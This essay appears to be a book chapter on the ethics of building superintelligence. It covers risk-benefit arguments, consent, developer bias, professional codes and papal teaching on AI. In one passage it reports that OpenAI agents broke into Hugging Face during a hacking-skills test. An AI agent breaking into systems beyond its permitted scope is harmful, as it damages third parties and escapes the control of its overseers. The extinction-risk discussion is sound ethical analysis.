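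That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers may remember only the piece they have been given. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He mentioned that a pause might make sense near the end, but his heading presents a conditional calculation as advice.

A commenter on the paper objected that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that we might not exist if they had. But most governments give little weight to people who will live in a thousand years, and many parents would take a risk to save a living child that they would not take for distant descendants. A decent person can care mainly about existing people, but it is much harder to justify giving future people no weight at all.

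The model also measures how long and how good people's lives are, and leaves out most other things they want. Bostrom considers that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because the young also want to save the old. Häggström replies that he cares about people who aren't born yet, and the model includes no matching concern from them to cancel out his. He also guesses that ordinary people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, would think the question mad. He cites no survey on this, and people who are dying might answer differently.

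### Are the benefits credible?

Bostrom mostly assumes that superintelligence could reverse ageing. The philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions whether it would solve our biggest problems. The paper denies that intelligence is a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit the lives they lead, and a machine might be superhuman in ways that are no use to us.

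The paper then presents a dilemma. Nobody knows how to build a machine with every possible mental ability, and such a machine might need so much time and computing power that its answers would come too late. A machine with only some of these abilities is more likely, but it might lack the ones a problem requires. Besides, some problems persist because people won't cooperate. In the paper's main example, climate change, a cleverer plan is of little use if governments refuse to follow it.

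This argument works better for climate change than for disease. Hardly anyone opposes a cure for Alzheimer's, but doctors don't know how to cure it. The paper's evidence for the limits of AI also dates from 2024 and earlier, and systems have improved a great deal since. Still, new medicines have to pass trials, as Moderna's vaccine did, and it could take decades to confirm that a treatment gives people decades of extra life. Partly for this reason, Bostrom himself expects AI systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates slowly.

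Doubts about what AI can do may weaken the hope of a cure more than the fear of extinction, because destruction is usually easier than repair. A system that could design a dangerous virus might still be unable to work out how to reverse ageing, so we would face the risk without getting the benefit.

We can add this doubt to the simple model. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people still live 40 years. Surviving the launch is then worth 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years, and launching beats never launching at any risk of death below 25%. But few people would take a pill with a 1 in 4 chance of killing them and a tiny chance of making them live for centuries. The prize is so large that it strongly affects the result even when it is very unlikely, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

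Medicine could also provide the benefits without AGI. Bostrom imagines that we become confident it will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most of us could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and he says it might make sense to wait that long for a safer launch. Anyone who accepts his reasoning therefore has a strong reason to fund ordinary research on ageing, and specialised medical AI, before taking the risk of launching superintelligence.

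### Why we let people drive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A heart patient chooses her own operation, but building superintelligence would be like operating on everybody at once, including healthy people and people who had refused. Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

In an earlier paper, Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström points out that this driver at least asked you first.

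But drivers impose risks on strangers every day without asking. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles people drive. If a driver needed permission from every pedestrian she might hit, nobody could drive, so people can't have a right to veto every risk that others impose on them.

We let people drive partly because each journey adds so little danger. Most people also benefit from roads, even those who never drive, because trucks bring their food and ambulances come when they are ill. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, so the arrangement is roughly fair. They also have to pass a test, obey speed limits and carry insurance, and voters can change these rules. We don't tolerate drunk driving, even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone.

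Superintelligence lacks most of these features. A few companies would impose the risk on everyone else, who impose no comparable risk on them. Nobody could avoid it by staying at home, and if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim compensation. Its benefits could be shared as those of driving are, however. If it cured diseases and everyone got the treatments, the people at risk would also benefit.

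Doctors deal with serious risks by asking patients for informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this can work for a whole society. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that if everyone may refuse, any project that affects many people becomes impossible, and if they may not, calling the result informed consent is misleading. Häggström instead asks for collective consent. He thinks there should be elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

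A commenter on Bostrom's paper had similarly complained that the calculation lets a social planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom answered that one can analyse an operation to help the patient choose, and that the analysis doesn't settle who should decide about AI. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply is a fair defence of writing the paper, but a company that relied on the paper to launch superintelligence would still be deciding for everyone else.

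Delaying superintelligence also affects people who haven't consented to it. A woman with terminal cancer hasn't agreed to wait, and a worldwide majority could vote to make her wait anyway. A majority vote to build or to delay still imposes that choice on those who disagree, but it does mean that the people who choose the risk are mostly the ones who bear it.

### Two theories of imposed risk

On an expected-value view, the right act is the one with the best average outcome, weighting possible results by their probability. Consent has no separate weight, though asking people may reveal what is good for them. A developer who holds this view can't justify a launch by showing that it is better than never launching, because a launch in ten years might be better still. The developer also has to count everyone affected, which on most versions of the view includes future people.

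Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He doesn't treat that number as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. This concern matters much less when the chance is 10%, which amounts to 800 million deaths on average.

Contractualists don't add up gains and losses across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time, so a small benefit to millions of people can't outweigh one person's death.

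Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison. Some consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. They can permit driving, because each of us is better off in a world with cars despite the small chance of being killed by one. Others consider the objections people could make once the outcome is known, including those of a person killed by a car. They find driving harder to justify, since when many people drive, somebody nearly always dies.

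Suppose a launch were certain to kill a random 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years. Before the lottery, each person's life expectancy would be slightly higher than it is now. In Bostrom's simple model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everybody dies, and he notes that we could read his risk figure as the share of people killed. Contractualists who look at outcomes would condemn the lottery, because nearly eight billion people would have an overwhelming complaint.

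Even contractualists who look at prospects would need to consider more than the average prospect, because the prospects of the young and the old differ so much. Suppose the risk from building superintelligence is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then makes everyone 2 percentage points safer. But an 80-year-old has perhaps a 5% chance of dying that year, so the wait lowers his chance of surviving to benefit by about 4 points. It lowers a healthy 20-year-old's chance by less than a tenth of a point. She already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give her, so she has almost no medical reason to hurry.

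Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. He also thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. A contractualist has to take the 80-year-old's objection seriously, since he may lose centuries of life. But many contractualists think it matters that illness would kill him, while developers would kill the 20-year-old. That difference is a reason to wait for a safer launch, though not obviously a reason to wait forever.

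### The standards of engineers and surgeons

Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI developers tolerate dangers that no other engineers would. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. He added that this meant a 75 to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Häggström dates the estimate to a 2023 interview.

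Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times the 1 in 100,000 limit that bridge engineers aim to stay below, and losing a civilisation would be far worse than losing a bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a bridge had a 10 to 25% chance of killing even one person, the government would close it to traffic. Amodei's wording could include catastrophes that most people would survive, but even then the two standards would be far apart.

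Bostrom could answer that the acceptable risk depends on the alternative. Engineers can be strict about bridges because people have other ways to cross a river. Surgeons operate on patients whose main artery has burst, although roughly a third of them die, because nearly all of them would die without surgery. But surgeons know the odds from thousands of earlier operations, and unlike most of humanity, their patients can't wait ten years for a better technique.

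Nobody has built a superintelligence before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers' risk estimates to those of a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses the engineers who write to him about the retaining walls, and puts the chance of trouble at 20%. He may give such a number only because he can't deny the risk and doesn't want to alarm anyone. Shane Legg of DeepMind once put the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best plan is to launch immediately when the initial risk is 5% and to wait more than nine years when it is 50%.

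Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they have so far failed to do so. He doesn't say how small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction in return for continued AI development, partly because he hopes that AI will save us from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

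## Bengio's change of mind and the effect of attachment on judgement

Bostrom's calculation and Häggström's objections to it depend on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Many of the best-known estimates come from people who have spent their careers building AI and would have to think worse of their own work if the danger were large. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, disregarded the danger for years before he changed his mind.

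Bengio began his research in 1986, hoping that a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as they do in physics. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he gave little thought to harmful uses because the results seemed so far from human abilities. Later he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI smarter than themselves. Bengio followed the argument but still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

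His reasons were common in the field. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and would probably be so unlike existing programs that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. In the meantime, he expected people to benefit enormously. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, but he says it never occurred to him that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code shouldn't be in everyone's hands.

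When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had argued in his papers that such reasoning needed ingredients these models lacked, and he had spent two years on a method that might supply them. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for more caution. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

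Much of Bengio's change of mind was a response to evidence. Like Hinton, he had relied on the danger being far away, and he gave up that excuse when the danger seemed close. But new evidence about timing doesn't explain why he had never asked whether some code was too dangerous to share. Bengio also says he was thinking a lot about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. Thinking about his grandson gave him no new evidence about AI, but it may have made him more willing to face the evidence he already had.

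Bengio wrote all this within months of changing his mind, so his memory was much fresher than Rotblat's. Still, people who change sides may exaggerate how blind they used to be.

Two years later, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied the same explanation to developers in general. They say that profit and national security drive the race, but also that people tend to "wear blinders so as to see oneself as being and doing good". They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda in support, but they offer the explanation as a possibility and did not study developers.

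### Kunda's coffee drinkers

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. Their wish biases how they search their memories for facts and rules, and they don't notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

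In a study she published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among the men, heavy and light consumers reacted alike. People doubted the article when it threatened them. Heavy consumers may have already heard that coffee was safe, but that would not explain the pattern, because the men had presumably heard the same things and the women's prior knowledge did not depend on how serious the article said the risk was.

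In *Hot Cognition*, Thagard and Kunda (1987) suggested that the coffee drinkers were demanding stronger proof, but admitted that they had no direct support for this. Kunda and a colleague later found some by giving people a detailed report of a study on caffeine and disease. Those who had reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths and rated its methods as less sound, but they still recognised which parts of the study were stronger than others.

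Self-esteem can affect judgement as much as health can. Kunda found that people tend to think their own characteristics make for a happy marriage. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reports three further studies in which people formed such flattering theories only when their self-esteem was under pressure. Bengio describes a similar pressure when he writes that accepting the danger means questioning the value of one's work.

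If evidence limits how far people can believe what they want, they have the most freedom to do so where there is little evidence. There is very little about superintelligence, which nobody has built. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says the uncertainty is so large that a group of developers can easily convince themselves they will find a good enough solution.

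But many AI researchers don't deny the danger. In a 2023 survey of about 2,800 of them, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is also high. If attachment distorts the judgement of people like him, it may do so after they have accepted the danger, when they conclude that their own company makes the world safer or that stopping would achieve nothing. Outsiders find those claims even harder to check than estimates of the danger.

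The AI researcher David Krueger explains differently why many of his colleagues dismissed the danger. After several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, he writes in *Facing AI extinction*, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. If Krueger is right, explaining the arguments should change minds, though Bengio, who continued his work after reading Russell, suggests that this isn't always enough.

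### Staw's failing division

Other experiments look at what people do after a decision has gone badly. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of its two divisions would get $10 million for research. The others learned that another executive had already chosen. All the students then read that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done either well or badly. They now had $20 million to divide between the two divisions.

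Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The division's need for money doesn't explain the difference, since a failing division may need more money whoever chose it. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision, and he called this escalating commitment.

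These were students spending imaginary money. Staw and two colleagues later found a similar pattern at banks in California, which tended to write off bad loans after new senior executives took over. This fits the theory, though new executives also have a selfish reason to blame losses on their predecessors.

The results of many well-known experiments on bias have not held up when other psychologists repeated them. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch lists biases likely to impair judgements about AI. He deliberately chose ones that had held up well, including escalating commitment.

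Staw's result doesn't fit frontier developers perfectly, because their models keep getting better and their setbacks have mostly been in cost and safety. OpenAI's founders responded to unexpected costs by looking for more money, much as Staw's students did, but anyone who still thought the plan was right would have done the same.

### Bandura on excuses

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, wanted to know how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without feeling guilty. He thought they keep the standards but find ways not to apply them, which he called moral disengagement. They may say that the harm serves a worthy purpose, describe it in bland language, or compare it with something worse. They may also shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group, play down the results, see the victims as less than human, or blame them for the harm.

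In 1975 he and two colleagues had students supervise groups of people and punish their poor decisions with electric shocks, though nobody actually received one. The students chose stronger shocks when they thought several supervisors were setting the level together than when they thought they were choosing alone. They also chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group as little better than animals.

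Many of the reasons people give for building AI fit Bandura's list. Curing diseases is a worthy purpose, careless rivals make one's own company look good by comparison, and an engineer who is one of thousands can share the responsibility with the others. But true justifications can fit the list too. A surgeon rightly appeals to a worthy purpose when she cuts someone open. If a rival really would build something more dangerous, that is a relevant reason, even if citing it also makes the speaker feel better.

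So we have to check the claim itself, and it helps to see whether people act as though they believe it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this test to developers who say that China will build superintelligence if they don't. Anyone who thought it would be horrible for either of them to build it would at least bring up a treaty. A developer who cites China but lobbies against every treaty is probably making an excuse.

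The people in these experiments were mostly students, and none took part as AI developers. Applying the results to frontier companies means assuming that developers are like everyone else in this respect. They probably are, but we can't tell from the experiments how much any particular developer's judgement is distorted.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares think is wrong at the laboratories

Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of the laboratories' founders before the laboratories started. They are also committed critics who want the work stopped, and they present much of their diagnosis as guesswork.

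Part of the explanation, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that AI researchers have got used to enormous risks. They cite anaesthesia as a precedent. By the 1950s it was killing between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades, although doctors studied the problem extensively. It fell roughly a hundredfold after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards in the 1980s. Two writers they quote suspect that anaesthetists had got used to a rate that was very good by the standards of medicine. That may not fully explain the delay, because better devices for monitoring a patient's oxygen also came onto the market around then. But the example is worrying for AI, because anaesthetists got used to the deaths even though they could count them.

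Yudkowsky and Soares also think the heads of AI companies fall in love with ideas that are supposed to make safety easy. Linus Pauling made a similar mistake after winning two Nobel Prizes, when he promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment regardless of the evidence. But Hinton stuck to neural networks for decades too, and he was right. How attached a scientist is to an idea doesn't show whether it is right, so the idea has to be tested. Hinton could test his on small networks that couldn't hurt anyone, but a plan for controlling superintelligence may get its first full test only when failure would be fatal.

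Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some developers don't feel what they say they believe. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some great companies would come first. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in this, and conclude that he wasn't really imagining his friends dead. Musk said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

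Bengio writes in his essay that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally", and in those years he didn't change what he worked on. That is better evidence of not taking a risk seriously than a calm tone, since cancer doctors discuss death calmly and still take it seriously.

Yudkowsky and Soares add an explanation that doesn't require anyone to become biased at work. In 2015 a person who thought superintelligence would kill everyone was unlikely to start a company to build it, so the companies ended up with founders who had persuaded themselves that things would be fine. Anthropic looks like a counterexample, because its founders cited the danger as a reason to start. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Anthropic's founders had persuaded themselves too, but if they say this about everyone who founds a company, it is hard to see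 what evidence could count against their explanation. They don't think their case for stopping depends on this psychology.

### Weizenbaum's compulsive programmers

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he also described young men who programmed at the university's computers until they nearly dropped, with rumpled clothes and unwashed faces.

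Weizenbaum distinguishes the professional programmer, who uses the computer to solve a problem, from the compulsive programmer, for whom the problem is mainly an excuse to be at the computer. He compares the compulsive programmer to a gambler who is sure that his system needs only one more adjustment. When a program fails, the compulsive programmer patches it without asking whether the whole plan was wrong. He is attracted by the power to make a small world that obeys whatever laws he gives it. Weizenbaum charges that technologists mistake this power for understanding. A program can work even if its author has no theory of why, and controlling an invented world teaches little about the real one.

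His evidence is what he saw at one university, and a company with thousands of employees can't be staffed only by obsessives. But the charge that developers' power has outgrown their understanding is more plausible now than it was in 1976, when programmers wrote the rules their programs followed. Bengio points out that today's engineers design only how a system learns, and that what it learns is complex and opaque even to them. They can therefore make a model more powerful without understanding it any better.

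Developers might answer that engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a good theory of heat, and that the engines helped scientists develop one. This is a fair point about how understanding can grow, but advanced AI could harm far more people than a steam engine, which could kill only those near it.

Bengio doesn't fit the description of developers who just want to control a machine. He also wanted to understand intelligence, and he still avoided facing the risks of AI for years.

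### Can a biased person be right?

The statistician R. A. Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc borrowed, argued that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because some gene could make people both enjoy tobacco and develop the disease. Fisher smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry, and Yudkowsky and Soares use him as an example of a brilliant man who deluded himself. He may well have done, but that doesn't refute his argument. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues made a stronger objection, which didn't depend on his motives. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, they argued, so if a gene explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of any such gene.

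Likewise, Brockman's journal is evidence that he was thinking about money, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

The critics have interests too. Bengio and his colleagues accuse developers of wearing blinders, and in the same paper they propose their own research programme, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals. Bengio founded a nonprofit to develop it. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years and would lose much of his reputation if it turned out to be easy to control. Someone who has publicly predicted disaster can become as committed to that prediction as Staw's students were to their failing division.

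A 1979 experiment shows the bias on both sides of a dispute. Psychologists gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred crime and one suggesting that it didn't. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted their view, and after reading both studies they disagreed more strongly than before.

Bengio warns that both sides, himself included, may be biased in this way. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry. If so, he has reached a conclusion he doesn't want, which counts slightly in its favour. But he may have other wishes he hasn't noticed. People are much better at seeing bias in others than in themselves, as Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, so a person's failure to find bias in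 themselves is only weak evidence that they have none.

Developers also know things that outsiders don't, because they work with unreleased models and see which safety methods fail. If they are less worried than their critics, this may be because they know more or because their income depends on developing AI, and often both are true.

It is sensible to give less weight to the word of someone with a stake in the answer, without assuming that the opposite is true. Suppose a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. A neutral tester would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. If she says this one is safe, the chance that it is rises from 50% to about 82%. A tester with shares in the company would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. If he says this one is safe, the chance rises only to about 54%, but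 if he says it is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that he is right. His reassurance is therefore very weak evidence, though his warning is nearly as strong as hers would be. For a committed critic, the reverse applies, and reassurance would be stronger evidence than another warning.

### Reviewers from outside the company

Bias is a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of how dangerous its models are. There is also some evidence that review improves people's reasoning. In experiments that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In one study they also judged other people's personalities more accurately and were less overconfident.

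People reasoned better only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. Telling them after they had seen it made no difference, even if they had not yet made up their minds. If AI companies are similar, they should know about a review before they begin testing a model, because a review announced after the results are in may only encourage them to write a better defence.

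In these experiments, though, people had no reason to want a particular answer, whereas an AI company wants to release its product. Kunda says the studies don't show what happens when people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Having to justify themselves even made people pay more attention to irrelevant information.

So a company should do more than explain itself. Before testing a model, it could publish which results would stop a release. The reviewers would need access to the models, because without it they would lack the knowledge that makes insiders worth listening to, and they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for their next contract. Ideally they would include both people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is extreme, because each group will look for mistakes that the other misses. And if Staw is right, the person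 who started a project shouldn't make the final decision about whether to continue it.

Even unbiased reviewers could disagree about what to do. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at 10%. Fermi thought caution meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

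## Codes, oaths and charters written for developers

An employee may start to doubt her work long before outside reviewers can catch her company's mistakes. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, wanted to help people in that position, and in his 1995 Nobel lecture he suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. Since then a computing society, a conference of AI researchers, the Vatican and OpenAI have published texts that such an employee could consult.

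### The ACM Code and the Asilomar Principles

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest society for people who work in computing, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. The ACM expects members to report any sign that a system might cause harm (ACM, 2018, principle 1.2). If their leaders do nothing, members may have to "blow the whistle", but they should check the facts first because a mistaken report can also do harm.

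Under Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code of Ethics, developers who can't reliably predict the future risks of a machine learning system should either reassess it often as people use it or not deploy it. Nobody can reliably predict everything a frontier model will do, so the principle applies to all frontier models. Most frontier developers would say they already reassess their models constantly. That works for faults people can notice and correct, but it is little use against a catastrophe that happens before the next reassessment.

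Under principle 2.6 of the ACM code, a professional's own ethical judgement is the final guide to whether she works on an assignment. A member who turns down dangerous work is therefore following the code, though the ACM can't protect her job.

The Asilomar AI Principles address advanced AI more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the January 2017 conference that produced them. The conference took place where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. Musk and Hassabis signed the principles. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, and its resolution, available on LegiScan, reprints all 23.

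Two of the Asilomar AI Principles are about racing. Under Principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Principle 18 is against an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons. So a company can race towards AGI without breaking either principle, as long as it doesn't cut corners on safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts don't agree on them (principle 19, "Capability Caution"). This was good advice in 2017, when Bengio and many others felt safe because they thought human-level AI was decades away. But the principle covers only the risk of underestimating future AI. It gives no reason to doubt the equally strong assumption that AGI will certainly arrive soon and cure every disease.

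In an article on principle 5, the Future of Life Institute asks how teams could check one another's safety work without revealing trade secrets, and how to include Chinese companies trying to catch up. These are the right questions, but the institute leaves them for readers to answer. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* objects that without openness about AI, the public must trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to interpret the vague ones reasonably.

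### An order to start training early

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to start training a stronger model on Monday because a rival is about to release something better. The company had planned to test the model for dangerous abilities during training, but the tests need another six weeks of work.

Under the ACM Code, the engineer should tell the manager about the risk. If the company's own safety policy requires the tests first, she can cite principle 2.3, under which professionals should follow their organisation's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. She should also disclose any conflict of interest, such as shares that will rise in value if the model comes out early, and she can refuse the work.

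The manager can reply that principle 2.5 restricts *deploying* a risky system, and nobody is deploying anything yet. That is a good answer for most software, which can't hurt anyone until somebody runs it, but an AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, and developers often let models act on computers while still training or testing them. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Principle 2.9 is more relevant, because it allows that the best option "may be to not implement the system" when harm is predictable. But the manager will say that this harm isn't predictable, and the engineer can't show otherwise without the tests.

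If he overrules her, she has to decide whether to go outside the company. The code lets her disclose confidential evidence of a violation only to "appropriate authorities", and it is much less clear who they are for a training run than for an unsafe bridge. A California law that took effect in 2026 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks.

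The Asilomar Principles address the manager's reasons better. If he wants to start early only because of the rival, he is cutting the kind of corner that principle 5 is meant to prevent. If he says that the new model is only a little larger and can't possibly be dangerous, he is making the kind of assumption that principle 19 warns against. Principle 21 adds that precautions should be proportional to a risk's expected impact. But these are duties for teams and companies. The engineer can't negotiate a joint delay with the rival by herself, and none of the 23 principles covers what she should do if her company ignores them.

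Neither text helps with the manager's best argument, which is that the rival will train a similar model anyway and test it less. Neither sets a level of risk that would be too high. The ACM admits that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and a code that covers both insulin pumps and book-reading apps is probably too broad to be one. The code would support the engineer in asking for the six weeks, putting her objection in writing and declining the work if the manager refuses, but she would still have to decide for herself whether the company as a whole is right to go ahead.

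### Oaths for AI developers

In 2018 two Microsoft executives wondered in print whether programmers might one day take an oath, as doctors do. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, responded by adapting a modern version of the doctors' oath for them. Those who took it would promise to be careful in matters of life and death, to respect privacy, and to consider whether their work was fair. They would also promise that their AI would collaborate with people and not supplant them. Read strictly, that last promise would rule out AGI as OpenAI defines it, because such AI would supplant a great many workers. Etzioni probably didn't intend to rule it out, but his oath is vague enough that each person who takes it can decide what it forbids.

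William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he wants to help develop dangerous technology only if there is no better way. He says that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to counter Hitler, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to get a bomb. He predicts that AI companies will make a series of risky decisions, each time risking that their latest system has become dangerous. His first principle for such decisions is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority available.

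Saunders's rule about Hitler is more useful to a developer who has doubts than a promise to be humble, because she can use it to decide when to leave. But these are one man's principles, and nobody else has to follow them.

### Why medicine's oath has force

The doctors' oath has little force without the licensing system around it. Medical schools use different versions, and a doctor who breaks one doesn't usually go to court for it. But a doctor needs a licence to practise, and a regulator can take it away. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council barred Andrew Wakefield from practising medicine there for dishonesty and for mistreating children in research he had used to suggest a link between a vaccine and autism.

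Doctors also know who their patients are, and the patients or their families can complain or sue. Programmers seldom meet the people they affect. *Responsible Engineering* gives the example of a data scientist who adjusts a program to get more clicks on advertisements and, without realising it, promotes content that makes teenagers depressed. The developers of a general model are even further from the people they affect, because they don't know what most users will do with it.

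People in computing once hoped to make it a profession more like medicine. In *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, Kremer explains that professional associations saw codes as a way to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. Early codes listed violations and threatened sanctions. The ACM can still take "remedial action" against a member who breaks its code, but someone it expels can keep working in computing. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. American engineers could take a licensing exam in software from 2013, but the organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had sat it.

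Reluctance is only part of the reason programmers don't need a licence. People learn to program at home, the techniques change every few years, and most programs are harmless, so requiring every programmer to have a licence would be absurd. But only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A government could license those companies, or each large training run, and leave other programmers alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested something like this to the US Senate in 2023.

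An oath outside medicine can also be enforced by a regulator. Since 2015 employees of Dutch banks have had to take an oath, and a disciplinary body can fine them or bar them from banking for up to three years. A similar body for AI would have to decide what counts as misconduct when an employee's superiors have ordered a dangerous project. Barring the engineer who trained the model would do little good if the company could keep the model and hire someone else.

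### Guidance from the Vatican

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It holds both the designers and the users of AI responsible for it, and warns against looking to AI for what believers should seek from God. Its discussion of threats to humanity's survival is mostly about autonomous weapons, so it offers little specific advice to a developer who fears losing control of a superintelligence.

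Pope Leo XIV went further in May 2026, when he called for people to "disarm" AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) explains that this means freeing AI from military and economic interests, regulating companies more strictly and letting ordinary people help decide how the technology develops. According to Catholic News Herald (2026), the pope also argues that "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral", so we have to examine a system's design and the view of human beings built into its data, as well as whether people use it for good or bad purposes. On this view, developers can't do as Oppenheimer described and build the technology first, then argue about its use.

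The pope also wants developers to work for the common good and not for profit, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026). His guidance covers motive, whereas the ACM's mostly covers conduct. A developer who took the pope seriously would have to ask why she was in the race at all, though she might still decide to stay. Someone who accepts the participation argument already believes that she serves the common good, and the pope's appeal gives her no way to check whether she is right.

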